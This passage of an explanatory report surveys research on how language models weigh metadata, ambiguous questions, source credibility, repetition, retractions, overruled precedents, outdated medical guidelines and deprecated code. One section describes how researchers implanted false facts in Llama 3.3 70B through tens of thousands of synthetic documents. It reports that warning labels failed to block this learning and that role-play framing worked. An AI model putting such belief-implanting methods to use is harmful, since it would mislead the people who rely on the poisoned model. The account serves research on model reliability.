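Adding metadata helped at both model sizes, but only by 1.7 and 2.8 percentage points. Tripling the size of the model helped far more, and even the best model failed three quarters of the pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may account for part of the difference. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a model close to the size of a commercial chatbot.

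To find out which line of metadata mattered, they trained more models with only some of the lines and measured how well each predicted new articles. The web address alone worked almost as well as all three lines together, and better than the country or the continent alone. About 35% of the addresses end in a country code, such as ".lk" for Sri Lanka, and 43% contain one somewhere.

An address also identifies the newspaper, including its city, its house style and the subjects it covers most. Some of the address's advantage may come from these details rather than from the country, especially since this comparison measured how well models predict text, not how well they choose between two local answers. The labels also could not replace missing text. When the researchers left out all articles from one continent, models predicted that continent's news worse, with or without metadata.

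### Assume, state, list or ask

A model that doesn't know the user's country can respond to the question about the drinking age in several ways:

- assume a country and answer "21";
- state the assumption, as in "21, if you are in the United States";
- list the main cases, such as 18 in the United Kingdom and 21 in the United States;
- ask which country the user means.

Language models rarely ask what the user means when a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, more than half of which human annotators had labelled ambiguous. The models almost always answered directly, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. They asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages, although a passage about one reading of a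 question doesn't show that the user meant that reading.

When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that the models detect ambiguity but don't act on it. This is only partly convincing, because many of the models also labelled a large share of the clear questions as ambiguous. A model that acted on these judgments would often ask users to clarify questions that were already clear.

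Newer systems that search the web and write long reports have the same weakness. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) began by studying how three junior researchers used such a system. Of the 176 questions that the researchers later reworded to add something missing, 45% had originally lacked a limit such as a place, a period or a population. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test questions.

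GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in less than 2% of its runs on each of three test sets when only these limits were missing. When technical terms and the user's preferences were also missing, it asked in 13% to 18% of runs, but in 55% to 74% it still gave no sign that anything was missing. DR Tulu, a smaller model trained for research tasks, asked in 1% of runs or less.

In one case, the original question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Its report would look sound to a reader who didn't know the original question. Across the test, the systems' sources supported their claims about as often as they did for the original questions, so checking the citations would not reveal that a report answers the wrong question.

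Answers with a stated assumption usually lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. This doesn't show that stating the assumption caused the loss, because models may state assumptions mainly when the gap is large, as Wen and colleagues point out. The scores also leave out a benefit to users, who can see from "if you are in the United States" that an answer doesn't apply to them.

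### What users do after a clarifying question

Most people seem to like being asked about their preferences before they get an answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting an apartment. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. This group rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the group that got an answer at once, and felt better understood. Few found the questions a burden. However, each question offered only two options, and the study did not test stated assumptions or lists of cases, so it can't show which of the four responses people like best.

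The questions also made people less careful. Each person received three answers, two of which broke one of the user's stated requirements. One recommended a lock with a two-week delivery time when the user needed it installed within a week. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading an answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%), which is what good questions should achieve, since these answers fitted their preferences better.

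People accepted 60% of the answers with an error in a part that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of those with an error elsewhere. They may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with the matter, or they may have liked seeing their own choice in the answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### When a question is worth the user's time

An assistant that asked for every missing detail would be tiresome, because nearly every question leaves something out. People don't usually ask each other for these details. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a shared task seldom asked when a phrase was ambiguous, and that speakers often seemed to leave phrases ambiguous on purpose to save time. When people did ask, they had often already acted and wanted to check that they had done the right thing.

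Needless questions also don't improve answers. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested models on conversations where they had to work out which object a speaker meant, with a penalty for every question. One method that asked questions identified the right object 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a model that never asked. After the penalties, the method that asked questions scored 0.486 overall, while the model that never asked scored 0.584.

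The objection is a good argument against asking every time, but it doesn't justify almost never asking. People let many ambiguities pass, but in an analysis of conversation logs cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), they were 15 times more likely than models to ask a follow-up question. Models can also learn to ask selectively. In the test with objects, one trained model asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and scored 0.938.

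A simple rule weighs the cost of a question against the cost of a wrong guess. A question is worth asking if

share of users for whom the default is wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of the question

The same default country can be fine for a question about the number of public holidays and unacceptable for one about taxes. As an invented example, suppose that the default is wrong for 5% of users and that users need 10 seconds to tell the model which country they mean. If a user loses one minute to a wrong answer about holidays, guessing loses 3 seconds on average, so the model should guess. If a user files the wrong tax form and loses ten hours, guessing loses 1,800 seconds on average, so the model should ask.

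Developers can build a similar comparison into training. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) simulates users who mean different things by the same words. Its method ranks a clarifying question above a direct answer only if asking it gets more of these users the answer they expected, and ranks the direct answer higher in a tie. This discourages pointless questions, but it counts every wrong answer equally, whether the error is in a medicine dose or the date of a holiday.

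A model can often give several answers instead of asking or guessing which one applies. Three drinking ages fit into one sentence, which a user can read faster than they can answer a question. Tax rules for 50 countries are too long to list, and in that case Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the country or stating at the start which country the answer covers. They also warn that frequent questions burden newcomers who don't yet know a country's official terms.

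How much an assistant should ask for clarification also depends on the user. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that the same request may be ambiguous from one user and clear from another. An assistant that knows a user lives in Toronto has no reason to ask which country's taxes they mean, unless the user has just mentioned a job in Chicago.

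## Can a model tell a reliable source from an unreliable one?

A model can give a wrong answer to a clear question because it relied on bad text. A user in Toronto who asks whether a certain cream clears eczema has left out nothing important, but if most web pages about the cream come from its manufacturer, the averaging formula favors the manufacturer's claim.

Whether a model can discount such pages depends on when it encounters them. A page in the prompt often comes with a name or an address, which the model can use while it writes its answer. The model no longer has access to a page from its training data when it answers, so the page's origin can affect the answer only if it affected how much the model learned from the page during training.

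### Training on documents labelled false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false facts. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One false fact was that professionals bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The trained models repeated most of the false facts and applied them in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

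In a further experiment, every document began with a warning that someone had inserted it into the training data to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the warning also identified the false claims. When asked, the models easily recognized that such documents were untrustworthy, yet training on them taught the false claims about as well as before. The warnings made a clear difference only for claims that the model already had strong reasons to reject because they contradict basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity that uses the cube of the distance instead of the square.

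An instruction to role-play worked much better. Here the training texts were conversations, each with a system prompt that listed the false facts, labeled them as false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed this prompt for the test, the model's answers no longer followed the false facts. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, where it fully prevented learning only for the most absurd facts.

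Slocum and colleagues suggest that role-play directs the weight changes to a part of the model that plays characters, leaving its normal answers alone. They did not test this directly. A simpler explanation is that the system prompt already contained the false facts, so the model could copy them and had less need to learn them. But the longer warning also summarized the false facts and had little effect, so copying is probably not the whole explanation.

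The model also learned the false facts equally well whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened learning somewhat, but only on some tests.

These experiments push a model toward a false claim more strongly than ordinary training does. Tens of thousands of documents repeated the same false claim, and nothing in the new data contradicted it, whereas a conspiracy theory on the web usually appears alongside rebuttals. But the experiments show that a model can recognize a label when asked about it and still learn from the text as if the label were not there.

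### Tags with a track record

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". They trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on definitions and question-answer pairs. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name. The question-answer pairs used only the alias, for example "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".

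Two tags, both meaningless strings of letters, each appeared in the definitions of about 1,000 people. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers. Definitions with the second tag never did, so if one linked an alias to Socrates, the answers about that alias described someone else.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. The definitions were all correct, whether tagged reliable or unreliable, so the only reason to treat them differently was the tags' past record. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it tended to be greater in larger models.

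The difference also depended on how reliable the tags had been. When each tag had been right half the time, the difference disappeared. When the good tag had been right 95% of the time, the model learned a wrong definition with the good tag better than a correct one with the bad tag, so the tag's overall reliability mattered more than the evidence about the individual alias.

One result does not fit this account. When asked directly who an alias was, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two stages of training. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one.

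### How both results can be right

Training rewards a model for predicting text, which may explain why the tags worked and the warnings did not. In the experiment with aliases, a model that relied on definitions tagged as unreliable gave a lower probability to the answers elsewhere in the data, which increased its training loss. Relying on the warnings did not improve a model's predictions, because each warning came before a document full of the false claim, and the best prediction was therefore that claim.

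The model could have learned to repeat the claim only after a warning. But the ordinary web pages in the mixture were about other subjects, so training didn't penalize the model for repeating the claim in its other answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw some evidence of the same problem in a small side experiment. They replaced the tags with "is" and "is not" and trained a model on the definitions alone. The model's answers reflected the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements when it was asked who someone was, but not when it was asked about details such as the person's country.

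The study with tags also compares a good label with a bad one, while the study with warnings compares a bad label with no label. Pythia did learn something from the badly tagged definitions, because its answers were slightly worse with them than with no definitions. It was trained on a few words about each alias, whereas Llama was trained on about 20 million tokens about each false fact.

Researchers could test this directly by first training a model on many falsehoods that carry warnings, together with other text that contradicts them, so that the warnings have a track record. They would then train the model on new falsehoods with warnings. If models use track records, the warnings should now make the model less likely to learn the new falsehoods. Websites do have track records, since claims on some of them agree with other text more often than claims on others. But a model can learn a site's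 track record only if something in the text, such as an address or a style, identifies the site.

### Jokes and fiction

A satirical article has the form of a news report, and its author relies on readers to notice that it can't be true. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, summaries that appear above its search results, presented jokes as real advice in widely shared cases. One summary included advice to mix glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, which came from an old joke on the forum Reddit. Another included advice to eat at least one small rock a day, which came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

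Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, explained that month that hardly any serious pages discuss eating rocks, and that a geology software company had republished the satirical article on its website. The article therefore appeared on a respectable site without the newspaper's name, which would have shown that it was a joke. Google then limited the use of satire, humor and forum posts in the summaries.

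These errors arose when a model read search results, but later experiments suggest that fiction also causes errors in training. In one version of the warning, Slocum and colleagues introduced each text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". This did not reduce learning, except for the most absurd facts. Llama had also rated most of the documents as obviously machine-written before training, and it learned from them anyway.

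Some trace of the genre may remain in the weights. In a smaller Llama model, a classifier trained on the model's activations could distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements. One feature it relied on responds to hypothetical scenarios. But the classifier failed on the most plausible falsehoods, and part of its success may come from the documents' wording, which often described the false facts as surprising.

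These experiments don't measure how often a model mistakes an actual joke for a fact. Jokes are rarely labeled, so they should be harder to recognize than the test documents. Models resisted absurd claims best, however, so advice to eat rocks may be less of a danger than deadpan satire about, say, a minor change in tax law.

### Which source wins in the prompt

A model that reads two conflicting texts can compare their sources directly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with 13 open models from four families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion weights. They built 7,440 conflicts about invented people, buildings, companies and other things, such as two tables that give different birth dates for the same person. The model had to choose date A or date B. The researchers asked each question once without sources and once with a source above each table, and calculated

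source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives date A a probability of 52% when no source is named, and 70% when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is then 18 percentage points. Subtracting the 52% removes any tendency to favor one of the dates for other reasons. Models also tend to favor a particular position, so every conflict appeared in both orders.

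All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title mattered little.

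When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually favored the same source as in their choices, and more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was clearly the reverse. So a model's stated preference between sources does not reliably predict how it will use them.

The ranking also doesn't show that models can identify reliable sources. The people and agencies were invented, so neither date was correct, and the models could judge each source only by its name. A false table labelled "Civil Registry" would presumably get the same advantage. A fixed ranking isn't always right, either. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found an individual, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, more credible on atomic submarines than the newspaper *Pravda*.

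### Repetition reverses the ranking

The preference for institutions disappeared when a weaker source repeated itself. Schuster and colleagues compared one table from a government agency with information from social media users in three ways. The "shift" is the average change in source preference caused by adding the second user or the second copy.

| What the prompt contained | Shift | Preferred source |
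|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |

Two users who agree are arguably some evidence, though they may have copied each other, but one user who posts the same table twice adds none. The models nevertheless responded to the amount of text rather than the number of users. A second copy from the same user affected them almost as much as a second user did, and a second user without a second copy had hardly any effect.

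Telling the models to judge the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the ranking. The researchers then trained Google's small Gemma 3 4B to answer prompts containing a repeated table the way the original model answers them without the repetition. A second, smaller part of the training objective kept its other answers the same.

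This training worked well when combined with a prompt to consider the sources. When repeated text without a source competed with a government table, the shift fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. When nothing was repeated, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The training had included only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so its effect carried over to new kinds of source. The method has not yet been shown to work on larger models or on real web pages, where copies are seldom identical.

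Agreement in the prompt can also lead a model to give wrong answers to questions it otherwise answers reliably. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When the researchers added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on the wrong mathematician without giving evidence, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

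### What a second report is worth

Agreement between sources is good evidence if they could have made different mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, and each report is right 65% of the time. One report multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Three independent reports that agree multiply the odds by 1.86³, or about 6.4, which gives their answer a probability of 86%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability stays at 65%, because they would have agreed with it whether it was right or wrong.

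Many real cases lie between these extremes. Three reporters at the same press conference share the speaker's mistakes, but each also makes separate mistakes when taking notes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much weight three agreeing reports from one source should carry when their errors are partly shared. They then gave models such reports and the exact figures needed for the calculation. The table also shows the weight that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the reports with its reasoning switched off. The probabilities are calculated from the same 65% and even starting odds.

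| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Probability that they are right | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 86% | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 65% | 2.9 |

Haiku gave three copies of one report almost as much weight as three separate reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which were allowed to reason a little, gave almost exactly the right weights. The strongest models can therefore do the arithmetic if someone tells them how the reports are related.

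Telling a model to count each source only once helped Haiku when reports were copies but made its answers worse when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly. With independent reports, they therefore ignored four of the six in each problem, and their probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points (root-mean-square error). A rule against double counting can make a model ignore real evidence unless the rule accounts for how much the reports depend on each other.

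### Tracing texts to a common origin

Nobody gives a model these correlations for real web pages, so it has to infer from the texts which ones share an origin. Newsrooms have the same problem, and many follow a two-source rule that requires a second independent source, not merely a second publication. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether software that measures similarity of meaning can help. Independent reports of an event scored nearly as high for similarity to the original article as rewrites of that article did. Accurate reports of one fire will all mention the same street and the same number of injured, so merging similar articles would remove real confirmations along with the copies.

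Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. *SLiMFast* (2015), a system for combining data from conflicting sources, uses the idea that sources with the same errors have probably copied from each other. For example, two websites that give a person's correct birthday may have found it separately. If both were wrong and had chosen their errors independently and at random, they would agree only once in 364 cases. But someone has to know the correct date to recognize a shared mistake, and this method can't detect accurate copies of a correct article.

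Sometimes the text contains no clue. As in the identical-text argument, *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that text alone can always reveal which records share an origin only if identical texts never come from different arrangements of sources. It also notes that two records can be independent for one claim but not for another. Two articles about a storm may take the wind speed from the same weather station, even though each reporter counted the fallen trees separately.

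A model may recognize that sources share an origin without using that information. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) deals with medical trials that lead to several papers. For example, a later analysis of WOSCOPS, a trial of a cholesterol drug published in 1995, has its own title and authors, but it is not a second trial. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) uses invented offices where two sources disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Models have to count how often each source was right in earlier cases and then decide where the binder is. According to Shao and colleagues, both studies show that a model can recognize such cues without using them. Training on the documents with warnings revealed a similar gap.

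### Why a model can't say where it learned something

A user who doubts an answer may ask the model for its source. The model can name a web page it has just read. But if the answer comes from what it learned in training, there is usually nothing to look up, because training keeps no record of which document caused which change in the weights. For a common fact, such as the boiling point of water, thousands of documents have contributed, so no single one is the source.

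Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether their model held information about a source. As it answered questions about an alias, they applied a classifier to its activations to try to identify the tag on the alias's definition. When definitions had the usual order of tag, alias and name, the classifier could not identify the tag or even detect whether the alias had been defined. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

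A likely reason is that models learn to predict later words from earlier ones. When the alias came first, the model had to predict the tag from it, so it learned the connection. Web pages usually put the outlet and the author above the text, which is the less helpful order. Developers can train models to name their training documents, but ordinary pre-training doesn't do this.

### Invented references

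A model generates a reference in the same way as any other text. References have a regular form, so the model can produce likely surnames, a likely title and a well-known journal without having learned a real paper that combines them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes papers that don't exist from real papers cited with wrong details, such as the wrong authors or year. The second error is easier to miss, because a quick search finds the paper.

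Models invent references more often on topics with little published research, as the result about facts that appear only once would suggest. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

Rates of invalid references also vary widely between models. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of research, and the share that were invalid ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek's model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Online search did not consistently lower the rates. None of these tests covers models released in the second half of 2026.

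Published papers contain far fewer invented references, because authors check at least some of what a model gives them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles could not be found even before language models were widely used, for instance because of formatting errors, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. By August 2025, invented references made up 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the four collections, and 1.9% in SSRN, an archive for social science and law. The researchers estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in all of 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

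Even a small share of invented references can affect many papers, because most affected papers contain only a few. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit of three leading conferences on language technology, where the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references until they were published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

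A published invented reference can gain credibility as other authors copy it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, even without a record of the work itself. This rule avoids mistaking obscure publications for invented ones, but it also accepts an invented paper as real once enough authors have copied the reference from one another.

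## What happens when a text is retracted or overruled?

A citation to a real paper can also mislead readers. Suppose a journal publishes a trial of a new drug, and 60 other documents repeat the finding that the drug works. The journal then learns that the data were false and retracts (publicly withdraws) the paper. The retraction notice is a separate document of a few sentences, and the old copies of the paper and the 60 other documents stay the same.

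If five later documents mention the retraction, a model's training data contain 61 texts that present the drug as effective and 6 that don't. By the averaging formula, the model will usually describe the drug as effective. Adding a year to the question often helps when an office-holder has changed, but it would help less here, because authors who missed the notice may keep citing the paper for years.

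### Retracted papers

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models without web search: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. The models received the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the cutoff dates that Thelwall gives for the models. The answers still denied the retraction in 82% of cases for GPT-OSS, 84% for Gemma and 88% for DeepSeek.

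When a model did recognize a retraction, its output often gave the wrong reason. For example, Gemma's output attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity to fabricated data and poor reproducibility. According to the official notice, the paper misdescribed the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

However, all three models identified the same 14 articles as retracted, while independent guessing would have produced less than one such case on average, so the models had probably been trained on similar texts about these retractions.

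The prompt told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and their responses often included a statement that the supplied text gave no sign of a retraction. A model that followed the instruction literally would have ignored anything it had learned elsewhere, so the rates of 82% to 88% may overstate how little the models had learned about the retractions.

### Why few false alarms prove little

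Thelwall also asked about 34,070 articles that nobody had retracted, from eight journals of the publisher MDPI. When the models received the full texts, they raised only 55 false alarms in about 49,000 usable answers. (Nearly half of the replies were missing or in the wrong format.)

A program that always answers "not retracted" would do even better on this test, with no false alarms. It would classify about 99.5% of the retracted and unretracted articles combined correctly, but it would miss every retraction. The models' answers were close to this pattern, so their low number of false alarms is weak evidence of skill.

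Given titles and abstracts, the models flagged 15% of the retracted articles and 0.06% of the others, so they did have some information about which articles were retracted. But retractions are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms is a problem. Suppose that journals retract 1 in 1,000 articles. Among 100,000 articles, a model with these rates would flag 15 of the 100 retracted ones and about 60 of the rest, so roughly four out of five warnings would be wrong. The share of wrong warnings would probably be higher for retractions less prominent than those in the test.

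The models also could not make up for a missing notice by judging the article itself. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in the research methods, Gemma reported errors in at least 97% of each journal's articles. In another case, a model invented a detailed retraction notice that alleged plagiarism and named the wrong journal.

A label on the text itself worked much better. Three of the MDPI articles had the word "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles. With the full texts, the models gave the right answer in eight of nine cases.

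### Chatbots that cite retracted papers

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on a retracted paper and mentioned the retraction in about 46. Naming the paper was correct, so the failures were the 28 or so answers that didn't mention the retraction. DeepSeek-V3 used a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 of its answers, so the low count doesn't show that it handled retractions well.

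Tools made for researchers did worse than general chatbots in a test from the summer of 2025. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, gave nine free tools five tasks for each of 15 retracted articles, including an overview of the topic and an explanation of the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for 8 articles. The research tools SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus did not do so for any article. This may be because several such tools rely on their own databases, which their operators do not regularly update from public indexes such as PubMed.

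### Regulations that change over time

A repealed regulation, unlike a retracted paper, remains correct for the period when it was in force. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built a test from 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. One question is about the value of goods that flight crew may bring into the country duty-free, which was 100 dollars in 2012, 300 dollars from 2016 and 150 dollars in 2025.

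The test has 3,050 questions, which two customs experts checked. Nine models answered them under three conditions: with no documents, with clauses found by a search program, and with the complete documents behind each question. If the correct answer contains one date and the model gets it wrong, the model scores zero, even if the rest is right. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, which had the highest average of any model when given the complete documents.

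| Task | No documents | Retrieved clauses | Complete documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight tasks | 35.4% | 57.1% | 68.5% |
| Find the rule for a given date | 46.4% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Find the rule for a date such as "six years later" | 11.1% | 32.4% | 59.7% |
| Correct a false statement in the prompt | 1.8% | 21.5% | 26.7% |

Even a model with information about a repeal can wrongly infer that the rule has changed. In 2016, the government repealed a 2010 order that set a 1% duty threshold for industrial machinery. The new order contained the same threshold, so the rule for importers did not change.

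In the last task in the table, the prompt contains a false statement about the rules. One such statement is that a 2017 order introduced tax concessions for makers of LED lamps. The order actually dealt with mobile phones, and the concessions for lamps came in 2022. No model scored above 27.6% on this task, even when the prompt also contained the right documents.

Sobhani and colleagues conclude that models follow a confident false premise over the official text. The scores don't fully establish this, because responses had to match long reference answers. In the example, the reference answer also covers a 2024 change in the legal basis. A model that rejected the false statement but left out one of the dates would not get full credit, so the low scores include both incomplete corrections and cases where the model accepted the statement.

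A high detection rate can be as misleading as a low number of false alarms, because a model that flags most wrong statements may also reject many accurate ones. In another task, models judged statements about the rules, and about half of the statements contained one wrong detail. Without documents, GPT-5.2 flagged 92% of the altered statements, but the published totals imply that it also rejected about 77% of the accurate ones. With the complete documents, it flagged 95% of the altered statements and still rejected about 36% of the accurate ones.

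### Overruled court decisions

A court that overrules a decision usually announces this in the middle of a long opinion. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can find the announcement. They gave five models the full text of the later opinion from each of 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases and asked which earlier decisions it overruled. Half of the opinions were longer than 17,600 words.

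Gemini 2.5 Pro named all the overruled decisions in 73.3% of cases and GPT-5 in 71.2%. Some errors were partial. For example, one model named only one of the two decisions that *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 2.1%, which is so low for a capable model that a technical problem seems likely.

GPT-5 scored 82% on cases since 1954 but 35% on those before 1882, though the second figure is rough because it comes from only 17 pairs. The models also had trouble confirming a link when the question named both cases. The right answer was always "true", but GPT-5 answered "false" 55 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times.

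These results suggest that a model can read the announcement that a case has been overruled and still fail to connect it with the right decision. They do not show how often a chatbot relies on an overruled case from memory, because the models were given the overruling opinion.

### Superseded medical advice

Medical societies replace their guidelines as evidence and drug approvals change. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the 2025 European urology guideline dropped its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer. A model trained mainly on earlier guidelines might still recommend the drug.

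For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about changes between versions of a guideline. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". Most of GPT-5's wrong answers were advice that had once been correct. It chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the outdated advice 15.1%, and the other two wrong answers 2.9% combined.

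Guan and colleagues then changed the year in the questions so that the older advice became the right answer. Across the models, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. The models had apparently learned much of the current advice without learning when it replaced the older advice.

Supplying the new guideline fixes most but not all of these errors. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline changes, giving them the old advice and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%. It might, for instance, recommend the new treatment but leave out a restriction on who should receive it.

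An incomplete answer is not always dangerous, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct. But two clinicians checked 300 answers and found that 144 did not fully apply the change, and 61 of those were also clinically wrong. Telling a small Qwen model to put the updated evidence first reduced how often it repeated outdated advice, from 5.9% of answers to 4.3%, but did not clearly increase the share of changes it fully applied.

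### Deprecated programming functions

The maintainers of a software library mark a function as deprecated when they want people to stop using it, often because they plan to remove it. Until they remove it, code that uses the function still runs, so a test that only checks whether a program works will not detect the deprecated function. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) measured how much scores fell when deprecated functions counted as errors, on tasks where a model had to update existing code. The method that best avoided deprecated functions succeeded in 80.5% of cases when code using them counted as correct, and in 50.0% when it did not.

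Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested whether models follow a notice about a change. They collected 270 recent changes to Python libraries and asked 11 models to write code that used the new version. An average of 42.6% of the programs ran when the models were given only a short description of the change, and 66.4% ran when they were also given full documentation.

These figures are only indirect evidence about deprecation. Of the 270 changes, 45 concerned deprecated or removed functions, and the rest concerned modified or new ones. Many programs failed for other reasons, such as wrong parameters. When a model did not adopt the change at all, it used the old function in 16.4% of cases. Most of the models were small or dated, and GPT-4o-mini was the only one from OpenAI.

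Deprecation warnings have a limited effect on the code that models learn from. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites research in which programmers eventually replaced only 22% of the deprecated functions in their code. Outdated code therefore continues to enter training data long after the warning appears.

### Which fields keep usable records

An unmarked copy of a paper doesn't show whether the journal has retracted it. If the retraction notice identifies the paper by a unique number, even a simple program can link the two. Where such notices are published, readers can therefore in principle find out whether a text still stands, but in practice they also need a record that collects the notices.

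The Retraction Watch database records which scientific papers have been retracted, and Labenbacher and Thelwall both took their retracted articles from it. Thelwall's results suggest that models trained on the open web have learned little of this information, even about well-known papers.

Lawyers in the United States use commercial services called citators, such as Shepard's and KeyCite. According to *Validate Your Authority* (2026), legal editors at these companies read new decisions and flag earlier ones that they weaken. This requires judgment, because a court may overrule a decision, criticize its reasoning, or "distinguish" it (find that it doesn't apply to the facts at hand). The services also make mistakes.

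Software cannot yet replace the editors. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes detecting overruled cases automatically as an unsolved problem, and cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. A free alternative is the *Constitution Annotated*, a reference work from which Zhang and colleagues took their 236 pairs, but it covers only Supreme Court cases that a majority of the justices explicitly overruled.

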